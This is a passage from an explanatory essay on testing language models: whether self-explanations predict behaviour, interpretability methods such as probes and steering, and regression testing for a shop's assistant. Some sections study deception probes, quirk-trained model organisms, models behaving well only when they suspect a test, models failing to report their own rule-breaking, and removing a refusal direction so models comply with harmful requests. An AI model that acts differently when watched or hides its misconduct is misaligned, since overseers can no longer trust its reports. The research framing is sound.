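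This is not evidence of privileged access, but it doesn't rule it out. Another group found a self-prediction advantage in cue tests with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the general pattern of its behaviour, which takes more data when behaviours are so varied.

Training models to write out the causes of their behaviour worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Without the training, the models' explanations did not improve predictions.

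### Do a model's explanations help?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign, and an explanation for each. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer for a similar case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The study covered 7,000 pairs of cases.

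Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 33%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with raw gains of 4 to 11 points and normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

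The normalised gain varied widely around these averages. It was 43% on diabetes cases but 6% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it contradicted this explanation by swerving into the men. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer.

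Some of the remaining errors come from the model's inconsistency. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that both answers and self-explanations vary between runs, so a single run can't show whether a model's explanations are faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this variation by sampling two of the models repeatedly. Even a predictor that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 78%, compared with the 36% they measured. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it. *From Plausible to Actionable* also notes that asking for an explanation can change the performance that the researcher wants to explain.

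They also tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Normalised gains were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the models' own explanations. For the GPT-5 models, the gains were 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Another model's explanations therefore provided most of the benefit. The rest might come from introspection, but a simpler possibility is that the same associations shape both a model's explanation and its answer. For example, a model that strongly associates chest pain with heart disease will tend both to mention chest pain and to base its answer on it, without observing its own reasoning.

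This result is compatible with the test that found no privileged access. The outsider saw one case and one answer in the study by Mayne and colleagues, whereas in the CHIVE study it learned from thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour. A model's explanation may contain information that an outsider lacks at first but can learn from enough examples.

The two studies disagree more directly about whether ordinary explanations help, but they tested very different behaviours. The classification prompts list a few features, and a useful explanation only has to identify which ones mattered. CHIVE looks for behaviour that surprises another model, including mistakes the tested model hasn't detected. A model that misreads a function because of its parameter names is unlikely to give that as its reason. The positive result probably applies more to routine classification, and the negative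 one to unexpected errors.

### Do explanations help people?

Most of these predictors are language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on general-knowledge questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each condition had 700 scored predictions. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 2.6 points, so the 2-point gain could easily be chance. The explanations may mainly have made people more confident in the same guesses.

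Language-model judges appeared to gain much more, about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But on one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, worse than tossing a coin. The judges could decline to guess, so part of their improvement may come from answering more often. The gains also varied with how the researchers changed the questions. An explanation's score therefore depends on the predictor and the test questions as well as on the explanation.

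### Asking what would change the answer

A user can also ask a model what would change its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on this. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, then had to alter those details enough to reverse its answer. The researchers ran every combination of the details through the model, so they knew which changes would work.

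When the researchers asked for a change of any size, 97% of the altered cases on the income task reversed the answer, but the changes were often far larger than necessary. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave it the largest possible area and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors 46% of the time. Such extreme changes show little about the point at which o3's answer changes. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, only 36% of the altered income cases reversed the answer, because the models changed too little. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

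Randomness doesn't explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the changes that failed did so under every wording. They also examined 30 reasoning traces from another model and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It reasoned as if an external system were making the decision.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer reverses. Across ten models, each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the success rate. The 2025 study had found no clear relation between success and general ability. But its smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues started at about 1 billion, so the improvement may occur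 mostly among small models. Their test was also easier to pass. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review will usually reverse a judgment of its tone, and they measured only how much of the original text was kept, not whether a smaller change would have worked.

When the models were asked to identify the key evidence before editing it, their edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but they reversed the models' answers less often. An explanation can therefore seem more sensible to a human reader while predicting the model's behaviour less accurately.

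### Do models know how they usually behave?

Explaining one answer is easier than forecasting behaviour across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models to forecast how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then compared the forecasts with the rates measured in nine evaluations. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecast and measured rates rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

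| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own forecast, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's forecast, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's own forecast, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast for AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
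| Other models' forecasts about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's statement about itself thus predicted its behaviour no better than its statement about AI agents in general. Similarity between models does not fully explain this. On tests of academic ability, nearly all the reliable variation was common to all the models, but on some tests of AI agents most of it was specific to each model, and the models still failed to predict it.

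Asking about "you" did change the answers on evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Models that saw only a description put their own rate about 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. A model's assurance that it wouldn't do something is therefore weak evidence. Where nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general, since the answers are at least as accurate and less flattering.

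These findings don't contradict the positive result of Mayne and colleagues. An explanation of a heart-disease diagnosis has to cover one decision and a few similar patients, whereas a forecast of how often a model gives in to objections has to summarise the model's behaviour over hundreds of conversations that the model cannot access. A model may be able to name the features it used in a single case without having any record of how it usually behaves.

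Even a model's account of its past behaviour may be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that models questioned about their own rule-breaking in evaluations named it and called it wrong less than half the time. A model that described exactly what it did but defended it would fail this test, as would a model that never mentioned it, although the first would be far more useful to an investigator. Separate rates for describing the conduct and for condemning it would show which failure is more common.

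## What do measurements inside the model add?

Replies alone can't show whether the shop's assistant overlooked the refund deadline or registered it and left it out of its answer. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that cognitive scientists faced a similar problem with people, which helped motivate brain imaging. Anyone with a model's weights has an advantage over brain scientists, because they can record every activation and change any of them.

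At each layer of the network, every token has its own list of activations. In Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers and the network has 26 layers. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions, so a direction in that space is another list of 2,304 numbers. To find how far an activation h lies along a direction w, they multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results:

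score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations alone. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how to build one for truth. The researcher runs the model on labelled statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false), and saves the activations from one layer. Training then finds weights that give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. The researcher tests the probe on statements not used in training.

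If the probe does well, the activations contain information that predicts the label. But the model may not use this information, and the probe may have learned something other than truth. Most true statements in such a set are also widely believed, so a probe that detected common belief would score nearly as well. Some early truth probes were trained only on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones, though later work has overcome many of these problems.

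### Honest text that resembles lying

In a harder test, Gupta and colleagues ran two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B on their own negative controls, in which the model deceives nobody, so any alarm was a false alarm. The probes' developers had trained one on facts that the model completed under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

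Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses in several settings, including sarcasm, the game "Wrong Answers Only" and an actor reciting a false excuse. Both flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% and the other probe flagged only 4%.

The probes therefore don't isolate an intention to deceive. They don't simply detect false statements either, since a translated lie is as false as a recited one. The aliens may have escaped detection partly because some of what they said was true. In a published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. The facts probe may also have raised more false alarms because its developers trained it on activations from unfinished facts, while Gupta and colleagues averaged its scores over whole responses.

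They limit their conclusion to these two probes. Even a probe with many false alarms can help choose which transcripts a person should read, especially where jokes and role-play are rare, but it can't support the claim that a model meant to deceive someone.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

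Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They replaced its weights with random numbers and trained a probe on its activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than guessing, although the network had learned nothing, because a random network still passes on information about its input. A review that contains "terrible" produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful", and the probe can learn to tell them apart.

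Beating random guessing is therefore too low a standard. Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on B copies of the network with random weights. If T is the probe's accuracy on the trained network,

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 4%. If none does, p is about 1%. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual 5% threshold if none does as well as the trained network, since 1/21 is 4.8%.

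They applied the test to three published kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. For film reviews, probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer but did not significantly beat probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third probe, on the small model Pythia-160m, estimated the coordinates of places from their names. The random copies in this test kept the trained model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned to represent geography beyond what was in the embeddings.

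Comparing a trained network with random copies of it shows what training added, which isn't always what researchers want to know. The trained network may well use information that was already present in the words. A probe that does better on the trained network than on every random copy may also have found information that the network never uses.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe can only look for something the researcher has labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that converts each activation into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Its training minimises

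loss = reconstruction error + λ × Σ |fᵢ|

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The second term penalises the use of many features at once. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, applied the method to a model with 2,560 numbers per activation, using dictionaries four and eight times as long, so the smaller one had 10,240 features.

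Researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "refund terms". The name is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. Méloux and colleagues report that other researchers have found apparently meaningful features in random networks too. Researchers can therefore use a sparse autoencoder to decide what to test, but a list of active features does not explain the model's answer.

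### Removing, copying and adding activations

Researchers have to change an activation to learn whether the model uses it. Ablation removes a component, for example by setting its output to zero. If the behaviour disappears and the rest of the model still works, the behaviour depended on that component. If nothing changes, the component may still matter, because networks often contain other components that can do the same job.

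In a minimal example from Méloux and colleagues, the input is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1.

| Experiment | Change A only | Change B only | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1, component set to 0 | Output 1 | Output 1 | Output 0 |
| Input is 0, component set to 1 | Output 1 | Output 1 | Output 1 |

If components A and B can each produce the output alone, ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, just as deleting one of two sufficient reasons from a reasoning trace leaves the answer unchanged. A search for the smallest set of components that reproduces the behaviour would return either A or B, with no way to choose between them. Setting each component to 1 in turn when the input is 0 shows that either can produce the output.

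Activation patching works on the same principle. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one that changes a relevant detail, copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how far the output moves back:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the shop has a 30-day limit and asks a model whether a customer can still get a refund. The purchase was 10 days ago in the clean message and 50 days ago in the corrupted one. The output is the "yes" token's score minus the "no" token's score, which is 3 for the clean message and −2 for the corrupted one. Copying an activation at the number's position from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the corrupted output to 2, so the effect is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.8. Copying an activation from the greeting raises it only to −1.5, an effect of 0.1.

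In the example with two copies, patching either A or B has an effect of 1, and the two add up to 2, so an effect of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the mechanism is in that place. The size of the effect also depends on how the output is measured. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the scores correspond to a 95% chance of "yes" for the clean message, 12% for the corrupted one and 88% after patching. Calculated from these probabilities, the effect is 0.91 instead of 0.8. If the clean and corrupted outputs are close together, the divisor is small and noise can look like a large effect.

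Patching needs controls, just as prompt edits do. Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features from runs whose prompts contained three worked examples into runs without them. This made the correct answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. As a control, they copied randomly chosen features and found that the useful information was spread widely, not confined to the features that differed most. They conclude that step-by-step prompting makes reasoning more faithful in the larger model. But the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the copied features could have carried anything the examples supplied, such as the format of an answer.

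Steering adds a direction w to the activations while the model runs, with a strength a:

new activation = h + a × w

If the behaviour then changes as predicted, the direction can produce that change. But a hard enough push in any direction will change something. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore compared directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more of the wrong answers became abstentions. An answer counts as uncertain if the model rarely repeated it when asked again.

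| Model | Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, "unknown" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 1 | 2 |

Pushing Qwen by the same amount in a random direction produces a 9-point change. Without that comparison, the whole 30-point change would look like the effect of the concept.

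### Good detectors can be poor controls

Steering with the direction a probe found can fail to change a model's answers, even when the probe is accurate. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. True statements exceed false ones by an average of 2 on the first number and 1 on the second. For unrelated reasons, the first number also has a variance of 4, while the second has a variance of only 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4. The second number gets far more weight because it is less noisy. If the later layers mainly use the first number to choose an answer, pushing along the probe's direction will hardly affect the answer.

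Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two class averages, Σ describes the variation within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction adjusted for noise, like the probe in the example, and a very large λ gives the plain difference between the averages. The best probing and steering directions were compared for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, at ten depths each. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were at least as close to the plain difference as the best probing directions were.

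In the main experiment on truthfulness, the best probing direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the plain difference, but on sentiment it steered about as well as the plain difference did.

Steering along the plain difference between averages can also fail badly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about places and people that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the fake names from real ones perfectly, yet steering along that difference made the model invent more answers. One sparse autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the fake names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times produced no more refusals.

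Part of the detection may have been easy, because the size of a name's embedding, which exists before the network has computed anything, was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly. Galeone and colleagues point out that a detector could also tell obscure real names from common ones, so it was not just recognising invented words. But obscure names are also rare words, and a random-network baseline would help show how much of the signal comes from word rarity.

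For a simpler behaviour, the same direction could be used both to detect the behaviour and to change it. Gemma 2-2B normally puts JSON data in a code block. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that distinguished replies with the block from replies without it. Adding that direction removed the block every time. None of 100 random directions did so.

Nobody yet has a reliable shortcut for telling these cases apart. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the size of the difference in activations did not predict how well steering worked. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a measure of how directly the model's output layer can read a concept, and describes concepts that are present in the activations in a form that can't be steered by simple addition. Failed steering weakens the claim that a probe has found the cause, though, as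 Gupta and colleagues note, the probe can still be useful as a detector.

### The refusal direction

The refusal direction mentioned earlier shows how an intervention can support a causal claim. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) removed this direction, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but kept their general abilities, so refusal depended on the direction. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, so the direction could also produce refusal. Gupta and colleagues cite the study as good causal evidence because it combines a prediction, an intervention and a check that the effect is specific.

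Later work agrees that a direction inside the model can control refusal, but has found more than one that does. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can govern refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those on safety grounds and those where the model lacks an ability or enough information. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much. The study attributes this to a core of features shared by all the kinds, alongside other features that shape the style of each refusal. The original experiments showed that one direction was enough to control refusal, but they did not rule out others.

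*Minionese* also describes a result that is closer to the shop's problem. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising that a request is harmful and for refusing it. When a manipulated prompt gets a model to comply, the model may still register the request as harmful. Its reply alone wouldn't show whether it had missed the harm or recognised it and complied anyway.

### Models trained to have a quirk

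Researchers can use auditing games to check whether tools that read activations give the right answer, because they know which quirk they trained into the model. They call a model trained this way a "model organism", after the laboratory animals that biologists study in place of people.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method affects the result. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained "students", fresh models that learned a quirk only from the outputs of a model that already had it.

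Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the originally trained models and 16.3% in the students. The rate was only 5.6% for students whose teacher had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The training method often made a large difference, but the method that made a quirk easiest to find varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Sparse autoencoders gave too little signal to include in the main results.

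Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of specially written training data may leave a trace that the tools pick up. A student may not acquire that trace, because it learns from its teacher's ordinary-looking replies, and a naturally occurring behaviour may not have one either. The best results also came from comparing a model's activations with those of the same model before it acquired the quirk. For a behaviour that emerged during the main training, there may be no such earlier version.

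Artificial training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models. Two showed the cake quirk equally often, about 71% of the time, but one of them had started to repeat itself in ordinary conversation. Across the 19 models, the logit lens, which converts activations into the words they favour, found the quirk more easily in models that were better at conversation (a correlation of 0.61). With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Still, some quirks may have been hard to read because training had damaged the model, in which case the tool's failure is weak evidence about how it would perform on a healthy one.

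The studies show that a tool's success on one artificial model is weak evidence that it will succeed on another, even when the two models behave alike. Both studies used models of about one billion parameters for these tests, and neither shows how well the tools work on natural behaviour in large models.

### Questions that no edit can settle

When changing the prompt can answer a question, it is usually the better experiment. It takes fewer resources, and tools that read activations did not improve predictions of the effects of such changes beyond what a transcript allowed. But some questions can't be answered this way. Suppose a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested but never says so. Making the scenario more realistic changes its details as well as the model's suspicion, and telling the model that the situation is real may make it more suspicious. Researchers can instead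 change the model's activations and keep the input exactly the same.

Such an experiment would start with a direction that separates tests from real use. The researcher would try it on real tasks that look artificial and on tests that look real, since it might only detect invented company names. Next, the researcher would suppress the direction and compare how often the model misbehaves with how often it does so after random changes that have the same side effect. If only suppressing the direction increases misbehaviour, and general ability holds, the model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested has probably been restraining it. The direction might also represent caution in general, so the researcher should check whether suppressing it makes the model more reckless in ordinary conversations.

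Friedman and Duede argue that measuring activations can't replace behavioural tests. They give the example of believing a statement versus merely accepting it for some purpose, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Either state could guide what a model writes and produce the same probe reading. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does. Likewise, a direction should be called "suspicion of a test" only if activation along it rises and falls with evidence of a test and affects behaviour as suspicion would.

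If its assistant runs on an open model, the shop could use the same approach to find out what happened to the refund deadline. It could train a probe to tell from the activations at one layer whether a 14-day or a 30-day deadline applies, then run it on the 31 replies that left the deadline out. If the probe usually identifies the right deadline, the information had reached that layer. To find out whether that information affected the replies, the shop would still have to patch in the activations from a message with a different deadline and see whether the replies change.

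## How do fixed test cases show that behaviour has changed?

The shop would not have known that its refund warnings had become rarer if it hadn't run the same 100 messages before and after adding "be brief". It will later change its return policy, its tools and eventually its model, and any of these changes could make the warnings disappear again. Software developers deal with this problem by regression testing, which means keeping a collection of tests and running them all after every change. A regression is a behaviour that worked before a change and works less well after it.

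A fixed test case for a language model, called a fixture, consists of a stored input with its full context and a pass condition. A collection of fixtures is a suite. In ordinary software, one failed test usually means that a change broke something, but a model can fail a fixture it passed a minute earlier even when nobody has changed anything. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as a pass and how many failures are too many.

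### A fixture for the refund warning

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The customer has given an order number and now asks, "The jacket is too small. Can I send it back?" |
| Tool result | The order system's record: one jacket, delivered 1 June, not a final sale |
| Other context | The system prompt, the return policy (30 days from delivery), and the date, set to 11 June |
| Settings | Model version, temperature, list of tools, software version |
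| Pass condition | The reply says that the customer can return the jacket and gives the right deadline, in any wording |
| Failure it guards against | Replies that explain how to return an item but omit the deadline, first seen after the shop added "be brief" |

The date is easy to forget, but if the software used the real date, the same question would need a different answer from 2 July, when the 30 days are over. To test a new system prompt, the shop changes only the prompt in the fixture. The last row has no effect on the run, but it helps anyone who sees a failure two years later decide whether the failure matters.

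One conversation can't represent all questions about returns, so the shop adds variants. One customer writes on the last day of the return period, one writes a day too late, and another asks about a return and shipping costs in the same message. A reply that offers the late customer a return is wrong. Without that case, an assistant that promised every customer a return could pass the whole suite.

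### What counts as a pass

| Pass condition | What it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Very little, if the stored text is right | Constant, because most changes in wording are harmless |
| Required properties | Faults that nobody listed | Few, mostly from unexpected wording |
| Judge with written criteria | Faults that the judge overlooks | Depend on the judge's specificity |
| Comparison with a stored reply | Faults that both replies share | Common when the new reply is different but equally good |

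Exact matching suits outputs with only one valid form, such as an order number. It doesn't work for the refund reply, because the wording can vary even at temperature zero. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping traditional tests for the conventional code around a model and using looser conditions for the text the model generates.

A program could check for required properties by searching the refund reply for "1 July" or "30 days". It would wrongly flag a reply that says "until the first of July", but the shop can add such wordings as they turn up. A more serious problem is that it would pass a reply that says "unfortunately, your 30 days are over".

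A judge model can tell these replies apart, but it also makes errors. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini whether 3,226 short programs were correct and compared its verdicts with the results of running the programs. The judge found only 40% of the incorrect programs. Its overall accuracy (80%) and precision (88%) imply that it wrongly rejected about 2% of the correct ones, which would be about four false alarms in a suite of 200 fixtures. It rejected one correct program because it wrongly claimed that "grunt" and "prune" don't contain "run".

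The programs came from a model and a version of it with further training. In the judge's ratings, the share of incorrect programs rose by 3 percentage points after the further training, while running the programs showed a drop of about 2. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is a small, old model, and current judges should do better. But a judge can make an improvement look like a regression whenever its errors are larger than the change.

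A stored reply is useful when nobody can list the properties of a good answer, as with the tone of an apology. Software can measure how similar the new reply is to the old one, but "until 1 July" and "until 1 June" will score as almost identical. Ma and colleagues point out that a similarity threshold is hard to choose. If the stored reply contains a mistake, a new reply that corrects it may fail the test.

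### Replaying tool results

The fixture includes the order system's record because a test against the live system would be unrepeatable. Live records change when customers return items or staff make corrections. An assistant with access to the real refund tool could also pay out money during a test. The shop therefore records each tool call and its result once. In later runs, the software intercepts the assistant's call, finds the same call in the recording and returns the stored result.

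Replaying recorded results doesn't work when a new version of the model makes a different call. If the recording contains a search by order number but the new model searches by email address, the software has nothing to return. Counting this as a failure would penalise a reasonable choice, while returning the closest recorded result might give the model information it hadn't requested. The safest course is to report missing recordings separately and have a person review them.

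Replay also hides faults in whatever it replaces. If the order system renames the field "delivered" to "delivery_date", the assistant may no longer find the date, but every fixture will still pass because the recordings contain the old name. Similarly, the assistant's earlier replies in a stored conversation came from the old version, so the test can't show whether the new version would have confused the customer three messages earlier. The shop therefore also needs some live tests, with a copy of the order system and a second model playing the customer.

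### Why "everything must pass" fails

Suppose the shop has 200 fixtures and the assistant passes each one 98% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 200 pass is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. A rule that all 200 must pass would therefore block about 98 of every 100 releases, even if none of them changed the assistant's behaviour. On average, each run of the suite would have four failures.

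Running each fixture three times and requiring at least two passes would help. A fixture with a 98% pass rate would then fail only about 0.12% of the time, and the whole suite would pass 79% of the time. But this rule can hide a real decline. If a fixture's pass rate falls from 98% to 80%, it will still get at least two passes out of three about 90% of the time, so it is better to record how many runs passed.

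Even ten runs provide little evidence about a single fixture. Suppose the assistant omits the refund deadline in 12% of runs on one fixture, and the shop investigates if it sees four or more omissions in ten. If the omission rate hasn't changed, that will happen only about 2% of the time. But if the rate rises to 31%, as the overall rate did with "be brief", the shop will see four or more omissions only 38% of the time. The shop could detect the original increase because it combined the results from 100 messages.

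### Comparing the new version with the old

Suppose the shop runs all 200 fixtures once on each version. With the new version, 14 fixtures that had passed now fail, and 5 that had failed now pass. If the change made no difference, each of these 19 fixtures was as likely to switch in one direction as in the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 is

p = 2 × [ C(19, 14) + C(19, 15) + … + C(19, 19) ] / 2¹⁹ = 2 × 16,664 / 524,288 ≈ 0.064

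The exact p-value is slightly above the usual 5% threshold. McNemar's formula gives (14 − 5)² / 19, or 4.26, which exceeds the corresponding threshold of 3.84. But the formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when few results differ, so the exact calculation is the better guide here. The shop could halve the exact p-value to about 0.03 only if it had decided before seeing the results to look for deterioration alone.

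The number of fixtures that switch between passing and failing is also evidence of change, although the paired test uses only the balance between new failures and new passes. To find out how many switches to expect by chance, the shop can run the old version on the suite twice and count the fixtures that pass the first time and fail the second. With 200 fixtures that each pass 98% of the time, this count averages about 4 and reaches 9 or more in about 2% of comparisons. Nine new failures would therefore be a sensible threshold for stopping a release. Fourteen are far more than chance would produce in such a suite, so something has probably changed, even though the paired test left room for doubt. The change may have fixed some fixtures while breaking others.

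Pass rates differ between real fixtures, so the shop should measure how many new failures appear by chance instead of calculating it. If a new version produces more new failures than any of 20 separate old-against-old comparisons, the chance of this without a real change is at most 1 in 21. The 20 comparisons take 40 runs of the suite, which the shop should spread over several days because the load on the provider's servers can affect the output.

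### Failures that must never occur

A threshold of nine is too lenient for some failures. If the assistant reveals another customer's address in one fixture, the suite's pass rate drops by only half a percentage point. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a separate set of tests for each kind of risk, such as standard questions for factual accuracy and a policy-violation suite for harmful advice.

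Each set of test cases can then have its own threshold. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes gates, which are automatic checks that block an update and trigger a review if any set doesn't meet its threshold. In the paper's example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted data every time, and have no security violations.

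A threshold of zero failures can miss rare problems if there are too few runs. If the assistant reveals an address in 1% of runs, running 20 privacy test cases once each will expose the problem only 18% of the time. Running each one ten times raises this to 87%.

### Updates without notice

The shop decides when to change its prompt, but its provider may change the model without telling anyone. The comparison of GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions, cited earlier for its prime number results, also tested programming. Chishti and colleagues report that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) cites the same comparison for changes in how the model formatted its code. The programs themselves may therefore not have got much worse, but a product that runs the output directly would still have broken.

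In an early study, Ma, Yang and Kästner tested how such updates affect an application. They asked five GPT-3.5 models to label texts as toxic or not, using four prompts, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. The texts were 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. One update, which customers using the general model name would have received automatically, lowered accuracy on the comments from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included examples.

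Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Random variation doesn't explain most of these regressions, because 63.8% of them were on texts where the model gave the same answer in all 20 runs at a higher temperature.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide in this study. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that labelled everything "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model scored with any prompt. On the GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions were on toxic texts, which made up only 42.5% of the set. The study therefore recommends testing groups of related cases, called slices, and raising an alarm when a slice's score falls by more than a set amount. A slice contains enough cases to average out some of the noise, and its subject suggests where developers should look.

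Chishti and colleagues tested for silent changes with 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times on seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface. Results were mostly stable for login and database tasks but varied more for tasks with structured data. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another added extra information around its output. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test the next day. They suggest a silent change was the cause, but a prompt that fails 20% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time, so chance could also explain the result. They acknowledge they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs are enough.

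### Which cases got worse?

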